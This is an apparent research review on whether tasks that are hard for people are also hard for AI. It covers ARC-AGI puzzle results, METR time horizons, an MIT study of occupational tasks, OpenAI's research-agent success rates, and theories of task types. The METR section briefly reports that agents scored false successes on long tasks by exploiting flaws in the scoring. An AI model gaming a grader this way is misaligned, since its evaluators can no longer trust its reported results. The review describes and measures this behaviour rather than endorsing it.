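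*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated difficulty from the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks, so luck affects its estimates less than it would with far fewer models. A newer family of models, whose results were not used in the estimates, also did worse at each harder level. But the estimates had little or no correlation with most of the human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and answer length. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and at −0.08 on another.

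This is weaker evidence against claim (b) than it looks, because most of these measures are poor guides to what people find hard. A question written for fourteen-year-olds may be easier than one written for ten-year-olds, and a long answer may be easy to write. The study shows that economists can't use these measures to predict AI's results, but it doesn't establish how far AI differs from actual test-takers.

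Human and AI difficulty seem to match most closely in mathematics. *RIDE* (2025) tested 35 models on 2,000 problems that a competition mathematics website had rated for difficulty, and the ratings correlated with the models' accuracy at about −0.52. A likely reason is that harder mathematics problems usually need more steps, and both people and models can make a mistake at each step. A medical question, by contrast, can be hard for students because few of them have learned the relevant fact, which a model may have seen many times in training. This explanation is uncertain, however, because Dreyfuss and Raux had earlier found no relation between ChatGPT 3.5's success and people's on school mathematics.

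People and AI can also agree within each kind of task and disagree overall, as in this invented example.

| Task | People who fail | AI systems that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Easier exam question | 60% | 5% |
| Harder exam question | 80% | 20% |
| Easier picture puzzle | 5% | 60% |
| Harder picture puzzle | 20% | 80% |

The same exam question is harder for both people and AI systems, and so is the same puzzle. Across all four tasks, however, human and AI difficulty correlate at −0.83. A forecaster could use human difficulty to rank the exam questions or the puzzles separately, but would need other evidence to know that AI will master the exams first.

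The published results roughly fit this pattern. Within exams, the questions that are hard for people are partly the same ones that are hard for AI systems. Between science questions and puzzles, the kind that is harder for people is easier for AI systems. The agreement within each kind of task is much weaker than in the table, and it may not extend to every kind. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on abstract puzzles, describes findings in which difficulty for people did not correlate with difficulty for AI.

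### Tests that people chose because of the gap

The reversal between puzzles and science questions comes from how the tests are designed. The ARC Prize Foundation designs every version of its ARC-AGI tests to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Professional exams are meant to separate good candidates from weak ones, so their writers leave out anything that everybody can do. An analyst who combines the two kinds of test will find that people and AI have opposite strengths, even if such tasks are rare in ordinary work.

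Suppose people and an AI system do equally well on 980 out of 1,000 tasks, people do much better on ten, and the AI does much better on the other ten. If one designer publishes the first ten as a benchmark and another publishes the second ten, the two benchmarks will give opposite results, even though people and the AI differ on only 2 per cent of the tasks.

Still, designers couldn't build a test that ordinary people pass and AI fails if AI systems could do everything that ordinary people can. The benchmarks therefore show that claim (b) is false for some tasks, but they don't measure how much of the economy's work it is false for. The four-axis index has the same limitation, since it has a puzzle axis only because designers made several tests of that kind.

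The exams that Li and colleagues used are less open to this objection, because examiners wrote the questions to test students, not to find AI's weaknesses. The exams contained almost no easy questions that most models got wrong. That result is informative, but only about written questions with short answers. A fair estimate for the economy would need people and AI to attempt the same tasks, drawn at random from people's jobs.

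The effort needed to design new tests is also evidence of how common it is for tasks that are easy for people to defeat AI. If such tasks were common, a new test would be quick to write. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the foundation set up a game studio to build the benchmark and tested each game on people. Some of that effort may have served other goals, such as making the games different enough that nobody could train for them, but it suggests that such tasks were already fairly hard to find by 2026.

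### How long the ARC-AGI gaps lasted

The ARC-AGI puzzle tests provide the longest record of a gap between people and AI that test designers have deliberately kept open. François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. A typical puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds, but the winning program in a 2020 competition solved only about 20 per cent of the puzzles. Language models trained only to predict text did poorly however large they became. Scores rose sharply only in late 2024, when models began to reason step by step before answering.

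The second version, from March 2025, uses similar puzzles that take people about five minutes each. The third, from March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions, so players have to work out what each control does and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while the best AI system scored 0.37 per cent.

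| Test | Early AI score | Best AI score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | about 20% (2020 competition) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 24% (2025 competition) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 0.37% (at launch) | 100%, or 81.2% in the standard setup |

The best scores come from ARC Prize, except the last, which is from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The human baselines for ordinary people in the four-axis index are 77 per cent on the first test and 60 per cent on the second. AI has therefore clearly overtaken the average person on both tests, and has matched the 98 per cent that science and engineering graduates scored on the first.

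The launch result for the third test exaggerated the gap between people and AI systems because the test's scores measure efficiency. A player's score on each level is the square of a ratio, which is the number of actions that the second-best of ten beginners needed divided by the number the player took. An AI system that finishes a level with ten times as many actions as that beginner scores 1 per cent on it, and a person who takes twice as many scores 25 per cent. The statement that people "solve 100 per cent" therefore doesn't mean that an ordinary person would score 100 per cent.

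The early models nevertheless failed in ways few people would. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one game, Opus identified the controls for turning a bucket and pouring paint, but never inferred that it should turn the bucket before pouring. The models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Breakout and played by the wrong rules.

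Some of the gap came from how ARC Prize ran the test. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in the standard setup, which discarded its reasoning after each action. It scored 38.3 per cent when OpenAI preserved its reasoning and summarised its older history, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. The second setup is arguably the fairer comparison, because a person who forgot their plan after every move would also play badly. Chollet accepted general-purpose settings like these, provided developers had not made them for the test.

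By September, AI could play in either setup. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and 99.9 per cent with its reasoning preserved, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels, so the gap between people and AI on this test had lasted less than six months.

Cheaper models show the same pattern. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, scored 89 per cent on the first test, 61 per cent on the second and 3 per cent on the third. It does about as well as an ordinary person on the picture puzzles but fails almost completely at the games, which ordinary people can learn in minutes.

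The rapid improvement may mean that AI systems have become better at learning unfamiliar tasks in general, or that developers have trained them on many similar games. The ARC-AGI-3 paper gives some evidence of such training for the older tests. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the numbers that ARC-AGI puzzles assign to colours, although nobody had mentioned the test or the numbers to it.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Claude Opus 5's progress on ARC-AGI-3 with its progress on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. The model reached 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, almost four times the previous record, but improved much less on Witness. It did well on a Witness game with common rules and worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results are consistent with the model having been trained on a particular kind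 of game, but they cover only one model and a few games, and the autumn's far stronger models might do better.

Which explanation is right makes little difference to claim (b), because the gap closed either way. It matters more for predicting whether the next gap will close, because only a general ability to learn would close similar gaps without anyone working on them.

Faisal reports that the foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, which will require test-takers to come up with new ideas. Ordinary people may not find that easy, in which case the series will have moved away from its original purpose, perhaps because puzzles that are easy for people and hard for the best AI systems are running out.

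### Whether the unevenness will last

The gap between people and AI systems may last longer in learning from experience. An ARC-AGI-3 player has to learn a game's rules while playing it, but people also get better at a job over months. Epoch AI's EBR-bench comes closer to testing this by having models play the complex board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that the models learned from earlier games. Those models predate GPT-6 and the other systems that mastered ARC-AGI-3 in the autumn, so the result may not hold for current models.

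The management scholar Ethan Mollick, a researcher on the "jagged frontier" experiment, considers AI systems' inability to learn permanently a major reason their abilities are uneven. If he is right, fixing this one weakness could remove many gaps at once.

Toner gives several other reasons to expect the unevenness to last. Developers can train AI on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, but can't easily do the same for business strategy or for planning three children's summer holidays. Some work also depends on context that is hard to write down. For example, one of her colleagues manages a university's research money using several awkward websites and out-of-date guidance, and has to know whom to phone when something goes wrong. AI systems are also easy to trick, which matters more in a public-facing or military job than in a laboratory. Finally, much work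 that looks purely mental has a physical part, such as an event planner's visit to a venue.

Several of these obstacles affect people too. A brilliant new employee would also struggle with the university's websites, and fraudsters trick human staff every day. Toner mostly describes the advantage an experienced insider has over any newcomer, which becomes a lasting difference between people and AI only if the AI stays a newcomer. Her argument about context therefore depends partly on Mollick's point about learning, but her argument about checkable results does not, because it concerns how developers train AI.

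Toner also describes the opposing view, that AI will soon be able to do everything a person can do from a computer, and firms will hire it as they would a remote worker. In another version, AI will take over AI research and use it to remove its remaining weaknesses. Toner accepts that people who hold these views may be right about the long run, but she thinks the path there is important too, because the order in which abilities arrive, and the time between them, can matter a great deal to the people living through it.

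In the ARC-AGI record, AI systems beat three tests that people had designed to expose AI's weaknesses, each faster than the one before. This seems to support the view that unevenness is temporary, but a computer can check the results of all three tests, so they belong to the group of tasks on which Toner expects fast progress. The ARC-AGI-3 paper similarly argues that current methods can automate any field in which a model has enough background knowledge and exact feedback on whether its answers are correct, and that which fields come first will depend on investment.

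Most benchmarks share this bias, so gaps on them are likely to close sooner than gaps in work that only an experienced person can judge. To find out how much sooner, researchers would have to pay experienced people to compare human and AI work without knowing which was which, and repeat the comparison with each new generation of models.

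## Human working time as a measure of difficulty for AI

Forecasters who want one ranking of tasks usually rank them by how long people take to do them. Working time applies to any job, but using it to predict AI's progress relies on some version of claim (b), that tasks have the same order of difficulty for AI as for people.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given probability, usually 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do them as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person 1 hour and another 4 hours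 counts as a 2-hour task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* × log₁₀(*T* / *H*)))

Here *T* is the human time for the task, *H* is the AI system's 50 per cent horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This item response formula bases each task's difficulty on measured human time, whereas the usual method estimates it from the AI systems' own results.

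Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points imply a steepness of about 1.35. On that curve, the model would complete 96 per cent of one-minute tasks and 22 per cent of 40-hour tasks.

METR counts something as one task only if it is hard to split up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, and checking ten thousand addresses against a list is a very short task, although it takes a person days. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of the long tasks, in which a programmer must write code to match payments arriving in different currencies and time zones, following 3,000 words of rules. Experts needed almost 24 hours on average.

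The horizon has grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

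Forecasts based on the trend have done fairly well compared with most forecasts about AI. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that the long-run trend pointed to just under 20 hours by the end of 2026, about half the actual figure.

### How well length predicts success

Over a range from one minute to a week, the time a task takes a human expert is a good guide to whether AI will succeed on METR's tasks. It is much less useful for tasks of similar length. When GPT-5 attempted tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that included its own time horizon, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

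If length were all that mattered, each attempt would be close to a coin toss, and only about 1 task in 64 would have six successes in six attempts. If attempts at the third of tasks with mixed results succeeded half the time, then about two thirds of the variation in results at this length came from differences between tasks, and one third from luck. Errors in the human times could account for a little of the differences between tasks, but the rest must come from features other than how long the tasks take people.

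Marcus considers human time a flawed basis for the chart altogether. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group. METR's professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. If a more typical group took twice as long at everything, every horizon would double, but the ranking of tasks and the rate of growth would stay the same. The objection is stronger if ordinary programmers fall further behind on long tasks than on short ones, or can't do the long ones at all. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that half the experts give up on can count as no harder than one they all finish.

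### Few tasks at the long end

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that by January 2026 its tasks included few that the newest models couldn't do, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the collection "nearly saturated". The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR had estimated that horizons since 2023 doubled every 131 days, and at that rate the interval covers about 16 months of progress. METR later warned that all horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

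The human times are also less reliable for long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points out that METR more often has to guess these times. Timing three experts on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work and yields one point on the chart.

Agents also achieve some false successes on long tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the runs scored as successes on tasks over eight hours. METR's staff look for such runs and correct the scores, so these runs inflate the published horizons only when staff miss them.

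METR's November update added much longer tasks, which should help, but the figure of a working week for GPT-6 Astra is still best treated as a rough estimate. The overall growth in horizons is more certain because it is based on many models, most with horizons well within the range METR can measure.

### Other subjects and messier work

METR has also estimated horizons in other fields. They grew at similar exponential rates but from very different levels, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If one kind of work has a horizon a hundred times shorter than another and both double every 3.6 months, the first is two years behind. Ranking all tasks by length would then badly misjudge their difficulty for AI, even if length ranked the tasks within each field perfectly.

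Most of METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. The instructions contain everything the agent needs to know, a program can score the result, nobody else is involved, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole than when programs checked it.

### A nearly flat curve for written work

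*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found a far weaker link between task length and success. The researchers started with the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what workers do. GPT-4 selected the tasks on which a language model might save at least 10 per cent of a worker's time, and GPT-5 turned each into short, realistic examples. Forty-one language models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, then wrote answers.

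People with experience in each occupation estimated how long an example task would take a person. They also rated five answers to it from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without changes. The July 2026 version of the study has 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks. Digital Watch's *MIT study finds steady AI growth reshapes work* summarises an April version, which reached a similar conclusion with about 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings.

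Overall, 60 per cent of the answers were acceptable, and the steepness was 0.27. When Mertens and colleagues applied the same method to METR's original data, they got 1.08. The table compares the MIT curve with one that has METR's steepness and the same success rate at one hour.

| Human time | Success with the MIT steepness | Success with METR's steepness |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 83% |
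| 1 hour | 63% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 37% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 17% |

Suppose one task is ten times as long as another, and an AI system succeeds at exactly one of them. With METR's steepness, it succeeds at the shorter task 75 per cent of the time. With the MIT steepness, the figure is 57 per cent, so ranking the two tasks by length is not much better than guessing.

A flat curve also makes the horizon nearly meaningless. On the MIT curve, AI has a 60 per cent chance of success at tasks that take people about three hours and a 70 per cent chance at tasks that take about four minutes, so raising the required success rate from 60 to 70 per cent shortens the horizon more than fortyfold. On a curve as steep as METR's, the same change would shorten it less than threefold.

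Growth rates have the same problem. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the task length AI can handle at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, a shorter doubling time than METR's. But when success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, a small rise in success is enough to double the length. If an AI system starts at 60 per cent on some task, a year of doublings at this rate raises its success rate to 68 per cent with the steepness of the MIT curve and 86 per cent with that of METR's. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report success rates. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models went from 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025.

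Newer models improved by about as much on long tasks as on short ones, while larger models outperformed smaller ones mostly on short tasks. There seems to be more than one way for an AI system to be better, even on this one measure.

The study also compares 22 groups of occupations. The steepness ranges from 0.39 in personal care and service to roughly zero in about half of the groups, and Mertens and colleagues conclude that the link between task length and success differs sharply between groups. The evidence for this is thin, because many of the groups are small and, given the published margins of error, a spread this wide would occur about one time in nine even if the true steepness were the same in all 22.

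The differences in average success are more reliable. Average success ranges from 50 per cent for legal work to 69 per cent for the written part of installation, maintenance and repair work. On the overall curve, success falls that far only when tasks become a thousand times longer. Some of the gap may come from the raters, since lawyers could be stricter than mechanics.

### Whether the survey made the curve flat

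If the raters were too generous, success rates would be too high at every task length, but the curve would not necessarily be flatter. Stricter standards give a similar slope, with a steepness of 0.26 if an answer has to match an average worker's and 0.21 if it has to be better. However, these figures come from the same raters, who are unlikely to spend two days checking the answer to a task that would take them two days to do properly. They may therefore miss more mistakes in long tasks, which would flatten the curve at every standard.

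The way the survey presents tasks is a more serious problem than generous grading. Each example is about 150 words long and contains all the information needed, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words. Yet the workers estimated that a tenth of the examples would take a person 25 hours or more. A market analyst might need 25 hours for a report mainly because she has to find the figures and get colleagues to explain them. If the example already supplies the figures, the AI system is doing a much shorter job than the one she estimated. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the survey leaves out work with files, software and other people. They note that the word limit, if anything, should have hurt performance on long tasks and made the curve steeper.

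Random errors in the workers' estimates would also flatten the curve. They would explain the whole difference from METR only if the typical estimate were wrong by a factor of 5.5, which Mertens and colleagues consider implausible. That calculation doesn't cover estimates that are accurate for the real job but far too long for the version in the survey.

Subject matter explains little of the difference between the MIT and METR results. In the MIT survey, the steepness for computer and mathematical occupations is 0.29, almost the same as for all occupations together, so METR's steep curve can't simply be a feature of technical work. The form of the test is a likelier reason, because METR's agents have to carry out many steps that depend on one another, while the models in the survey write a single answer. The MIT result is therefore good evidence that task length poorly predicts how well AI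 writes short answers from complete information, but weak evidence about jobs that an agent has to complete from start to finish.

### OpenAI's results by length and by kind of work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents succeed on their own at tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them.

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
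| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, doubling the length of a task cut the success rate by 11 percentage points. In METR's formula, that corresponds to a steepness of about 1.5, which is far from the MIT result and slightly above the value for Claude Opus 4.5. Length therefore seems to matter for agents doing real work as well as on METR's tidy tasks, although this estimate rests on only two data points.

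The same two points give a 50 per cent horizon of a little over two hours, compared with about a week for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. Naam makes a similar comparison at 80 per cent success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for unclear or impossible requests, and 9 minutes for Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast, which would leave a factor of three or four for the messiness of real work.

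Success also varied widely by kind of work. Agents' success rate was 79 per cent on tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent on tasks that involved launching them, and 25 per cent on tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (the systems that run finished models for users). For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure.

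Task length alone could produce these figures, so they don't prove that the kind of work matters more than its length. With a steepness of 1.5, success falls from 79 to 25 per cent when tasks become about 40 times longer. Length would explain the whole gap if checking on a training run takes a person five minutes and a typical piece of serving code takes a little over three hours.

To see which figures would settle the question, suppose agents receive 100 monitoring tasks, 90 of them short, and 100 serving-code tasks, 90 of them long.

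| | Success if only length matters | Success if only kind matters |
|---|---|---|
| Short monitoring tasks (90) | 86% | 79% |
| Long monitoring tasks (10) | 18% | 79% |
| Short serving-code tasks (10) | 86% | 25% |
| Long serving-code tasks (90) | 18% | 25% |
| All monitoring tasks | 79% | 79% |
| All serving-code tasks | 25% | 25% |
| All short tasks | 86% | 74% |
| All long tasks | 18% | 30% |

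In both columns, success varies by kind of work and falls with task length, so separate breakdowns by kind and by length can't easily distinguish the two explanations. To tell them apart, OpenAI would have to publish success rates for each kind of work at each length. The most informative cases would be the rare ones, which here are long monitoring tasks and short pieces of serving code.

Even that table would cover only the tasks that staff chose to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in that choice. The success rate will rise if researchers learn which requests work, and fall if they trust better agents with harder problems. If they delegate a long task only when it looks straightforward,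 length will also appear to matter less than it does.

The scoring narrowed the sample further. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and left out the uncertain ones, which probably removed much of the work that is hard to judge. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report also needed a person to step in at least once. A cleaner test would give agents a random sample of the researchers' tasks, including some that nobody would have delegated, and have experienced staff judge all the results.

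### What length captures and what it leaves out

When a task requires an agent to get many connected steps right, its length is a useful measure of difficulty. METR's tests and OpenAI's records both support this, though their tasks are very different. A forecaster could rank tasks by length within each kind of work and give each kind its own horizon. If the horizons all grew at about the same rate, as METR's results for other fields suggest, the forecaster would need to know only how far each kind lags behind software.

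Some work may have no time horizon. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tasks in METR's November update that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reading and scoring an argument presumably takes a person far less than a week, so ranking tasks by how long they take people would put this one well within the reach of current models.

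A separate time horizon for judgment tasks would help only if AI did better on the shorter ones. If a model misjudges a one-page argument as often as a ten-page one, length doesn't measure how difficult these tasks are for it, and the doubling trend on METR's chart can't be used to predict when AI will judge arguments well.

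## What a theory of task types has to explain

Where the time a task takes people is a poor guide to whether AI will succeed at it, a forecaster needs a theory of task types. A task type is a group of tasks that share a feature that predicts how well AI does them, independently of how hard people find them. Researchers have proposed several such features, including similarity to the training data, whether a computer can check the results, and whether the task requires skills that nobody writes down.

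### Four facts and a test

A theory of task types has to explain four facts about language models:

- They pass exams but struggle in the jobs for which those exams select people.
- They get different results on tasks that look nearly identical.
- Models from different developers share many strengths and weaknesses.
- The pattern shifts over time. For example, models wrote fluent essays well before they could do competition mathematics.

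A theory of task types also has to predict success on tasks that nobody has given to an AI system, using features of the tasks that researchers chose in advance. This is harder than explaining the four facts, because researchers already know those facts and can shape a theory to fit them.

The gap between exam and job performance is puzzling mainly because exams predict people's job performance quite well. A trainee accountant who passes has usually spent years working with real accounts and learned much that the exam doesn't cover, whereas a language model may pass because it has read thousands of practice questions. The similarity between different developers' models is easier to explain, since they train on much the same text with much the same methods. This similarity mostly rules out theories that attribute each model's gaps in ability to chance.

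### Similarity to what a system has seen

In *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs*, Cunningham (2025) proposes that success depends on how similar a task is to those in the training data. He defines similarity precisely by treating each question as a list of features.

Take the price of a flat, measured as the amount above or below the city's average. Suppose that four features matter: whether the flat is large (1) or small (−1), central or remote, new or old, and quiet or noisy. The answer is

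price difference = *w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + *w*₃*q*₃ + *w*₄*q*₄

where each *q* is a feature and each *w* is the unknown amount that the feature adds or takes away. Anyone who has seen no flats expects each *w* to be zero, give or take, with a variance of σ².

A person has seen the prices of flats A and B below, and a language model has seen those of A, C and D. The four questions are mutually orthogonal, which means that multiplying any two of them feature by feature and adding the products gives zero. Here, knowing the answer to one question therefore doesn't help in guessing another.

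From A and B, the person can work out *w*₁ + *w*₂, but not how much of it comes from size and how much from location. The questions someone can answer exactly are those they can build by scaling and adding questions they have already seen. Mathematicians call this set the span. Cunningham proves that

expected squared error = σ² × (distance of the new question from the span)²

The table gives the errors in units of σ².

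| Question | Person's error | Language model's error |
|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 1, 1, 1), large, central, new, quiet | 0 | 0 |
| B: (1, 1, −1, −1), large, central, old, noisy | 0 | 4 |
| C: (1, −1, 1, −1), large, remote, new, noisy | 4 | 0 |
| D: (1, −1, −1, 1), large, remote, old, quiet | 4 | 0 |
| Each of the 8 questions with an odd number of −1s | 2 | 1 |
| Average over all 16 possible questions | 2 | 1 |

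The four questions not listed are A to D with every sign reversed, and they have the same errors as the originals. A mixed question such as (1, 1, 1, −1) is half of A plus half of B plus half of C minus half of D. The person lacks two of those parts and the language model lacks one. The averages also follow from the general formula σ²(*p* − *r*), where *p* is the number of features and *r* is the number of independent questions seen.

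The language model's average error is half the person's, and it does better on 12 of the 16 questions. But on B the person knows the exact answer, while the model's error is 4, the same as that of someone who has never seen a flat. No single ranking of the questions by difficulty fits both the model and the person.

This accounts for the first fact if exam questions resemble published ones and a job's questions concern particular clients and systems. It partly accounts for the second. Changing the second and fourth features of A, which the language model knows, gives C, which it also knows. Changing the third and fourth gives B, on which it fails completely. Both new questions differ from A in two features, so counting the changes would not have predicted this difference. But the theory doesn't cover changes of wording that leave every relevant feature the same.

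Different developers' models resemble one another because they share training text. The pattern shifts because developers add new data. For example, a developer who adds B to the training data removes the failure.

Predicting success on an untried task is harder. The forecaster needs to know which features of the task matter and what the model was trained on, and developers rarely publish their training data. Cunningham instead makes rougher predictions about how much people will use chatbots. He expects programmers to use them a lot if they work in Python but little if they work with a company's private software, because only the Python problems resemble questions on the internet.

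Cunningham's summary of the theory is that language models have seen more than people but are worse at extrapolating from it. The claim about extrapolation doesn't follow from the mathematics, and Cunningham states it as an additional assumption. In the example, the person and the language model use the same rule of inference and both draw every conclusion their data allow, so the failure on B comes from a missing data point, not from poor reasoning.

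The extra assumption matters because it decides who does better on the questions that neither the person nor the model has seen. Suppose that a language model's errors on the eight mixed questions were three times as large as the rule implies. Its error there would be 3, against the person's 2, and it would be ahead only on C, D and their reversals. Researchers could test the assumption by inventing a subject, giving people and an AI system the same few examples, and comparing their answers to new questions.

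A system that only pools existing knowledge can still outperform everyone it learned from. Suppose a second person has seen C and D. A language model trained on both people's examples then has no error on any question, including the eight mixed questions on which each person has an error of 2.

This theory assumes that anyone with enough information reaches the answer at once, which leaves out the effort of working things out. It therefore has trouble explaining famous open theorems, several of which AI systems proved in 2026. In mathematics, the axioms already determine whether a theorem follows, so mathematicians had all the information they needed, but they still failed for decades. Cunningham admits that chores such as alphabetizing a list also don't fit well, because the user already has all the information.

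### Random gaps in what a model knows

The economist Joshua Gans uses a related idea in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* to explain why nearly identical tasks get different results. In his model, tasks lie along a line, and an AI system has the right answers at randomly scattered points. It interpolates between these points, and its expected error is largest midway between two neighboring ones.

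Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80 per cent of the distance on long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Similarly, a user with a random task is more likely to land in a wide gap than the proportion of wide gaps would suggest. If a larger model has twice as many known points, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres and average errors fall, but the unevenness remains because 80 per cent of the distance is still on long spans.

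The theory that gaps in AI capability are random doesn't pass the test of prediction, because a forecaster can't use it to predict which tasks models will fail. It also needs shared training data to explain why different developers' models fail on the same tasks.

Gaps can also appear inside a learned rule. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a neural network made predictions about a board. The right prediction depended on the board's history as well as its current state. The network learned an uneven version of the simpler rule underlying this task, which explained some of its failures. Other failures remained even when the network had an exact version of the simpler rule. If large language models learn in a similar way, a list of their training topics will not reveal every gap.

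### Tasks with a clear result

Acemoglu calls a task easy to learn if its outcome is observable and the link from action to result is simple. Sorting parcels by postcode meets both conditions. Choosing a site for a shop has an observable outcome, profit, but the profit comes years later and depends on rents, rivals and roadworks. Advising a quarrelling family meets neither condition. Hard-to-learn tasks depend heavily on context and lack an objective measure of success from which a machine could learn.

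Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. He uses the distinction to argue that even this modest estimate could be too high, because the early evidence comes from easy-to-learn tasks.

Exams and jobs fit the distinction well, since an exam has a marking scheme and a job mostly doesn't. Tasks that need memory of a workplace fit too, because they depend on context. Open theorems fit only half of it. Their outcome is perfectly observable, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line, but the link from a first idea to a finished proof is about as complicated as any in intellectual work. AI's success with these theorems suggests that a clear result matters more than a simple link when a computer can make enormous numbers of attempts.

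In a post quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls verifiability the most predictive feature of a task because it determines how far an AI system can practise. To practise, the system must be able to start again after each attempt and make many attempts efficiently, and a program must be able to reward the good ones. Karpathy accepts that AI can learn other tasks by imitating people or generalising, but he expects less from those methods.

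Jason Wei, another AI researcher, turns the idea into a law in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. The more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good answer is.
- A check takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The check closely tracks real quality.
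- It can rank answers as well as accept or reject them.

Checking is often easier than doing, but not always. Wei points out that anyone can verify a finished sudoku in moments, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. Preparation can make checking easier, as when an examiner writes an answer key once and then uses it to mark thousands of scripts.

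This theory handles open theorems better than its rivals do. Wei notes that a system working on one unsolved problem doesn't need to generalise, because it can keep trying and checking answers to that problem. The theory also explains why the pattern shifted towards mathematics and code once developers began using reinforcement learning at scale, and why developers that use the same kinds of checks have models with similar strengths. People can also rate a task's verifiability before any AI system tries it, which is a large advantage over theories based on similarity to secret training data.

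Much of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Wei argues that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he observes that benchmarks without an easy check rarely become popular, so there are few of them for comparison. In another post quoted by Willison, Karpathy contrasts ChatGPT's voice mode, which fumbles simple questions, with OpenAI's best coding model, which can reorganise a whole code base in an hour. Willison notes that the voice mode runs on a much older model, so its age could explain much of the difference.

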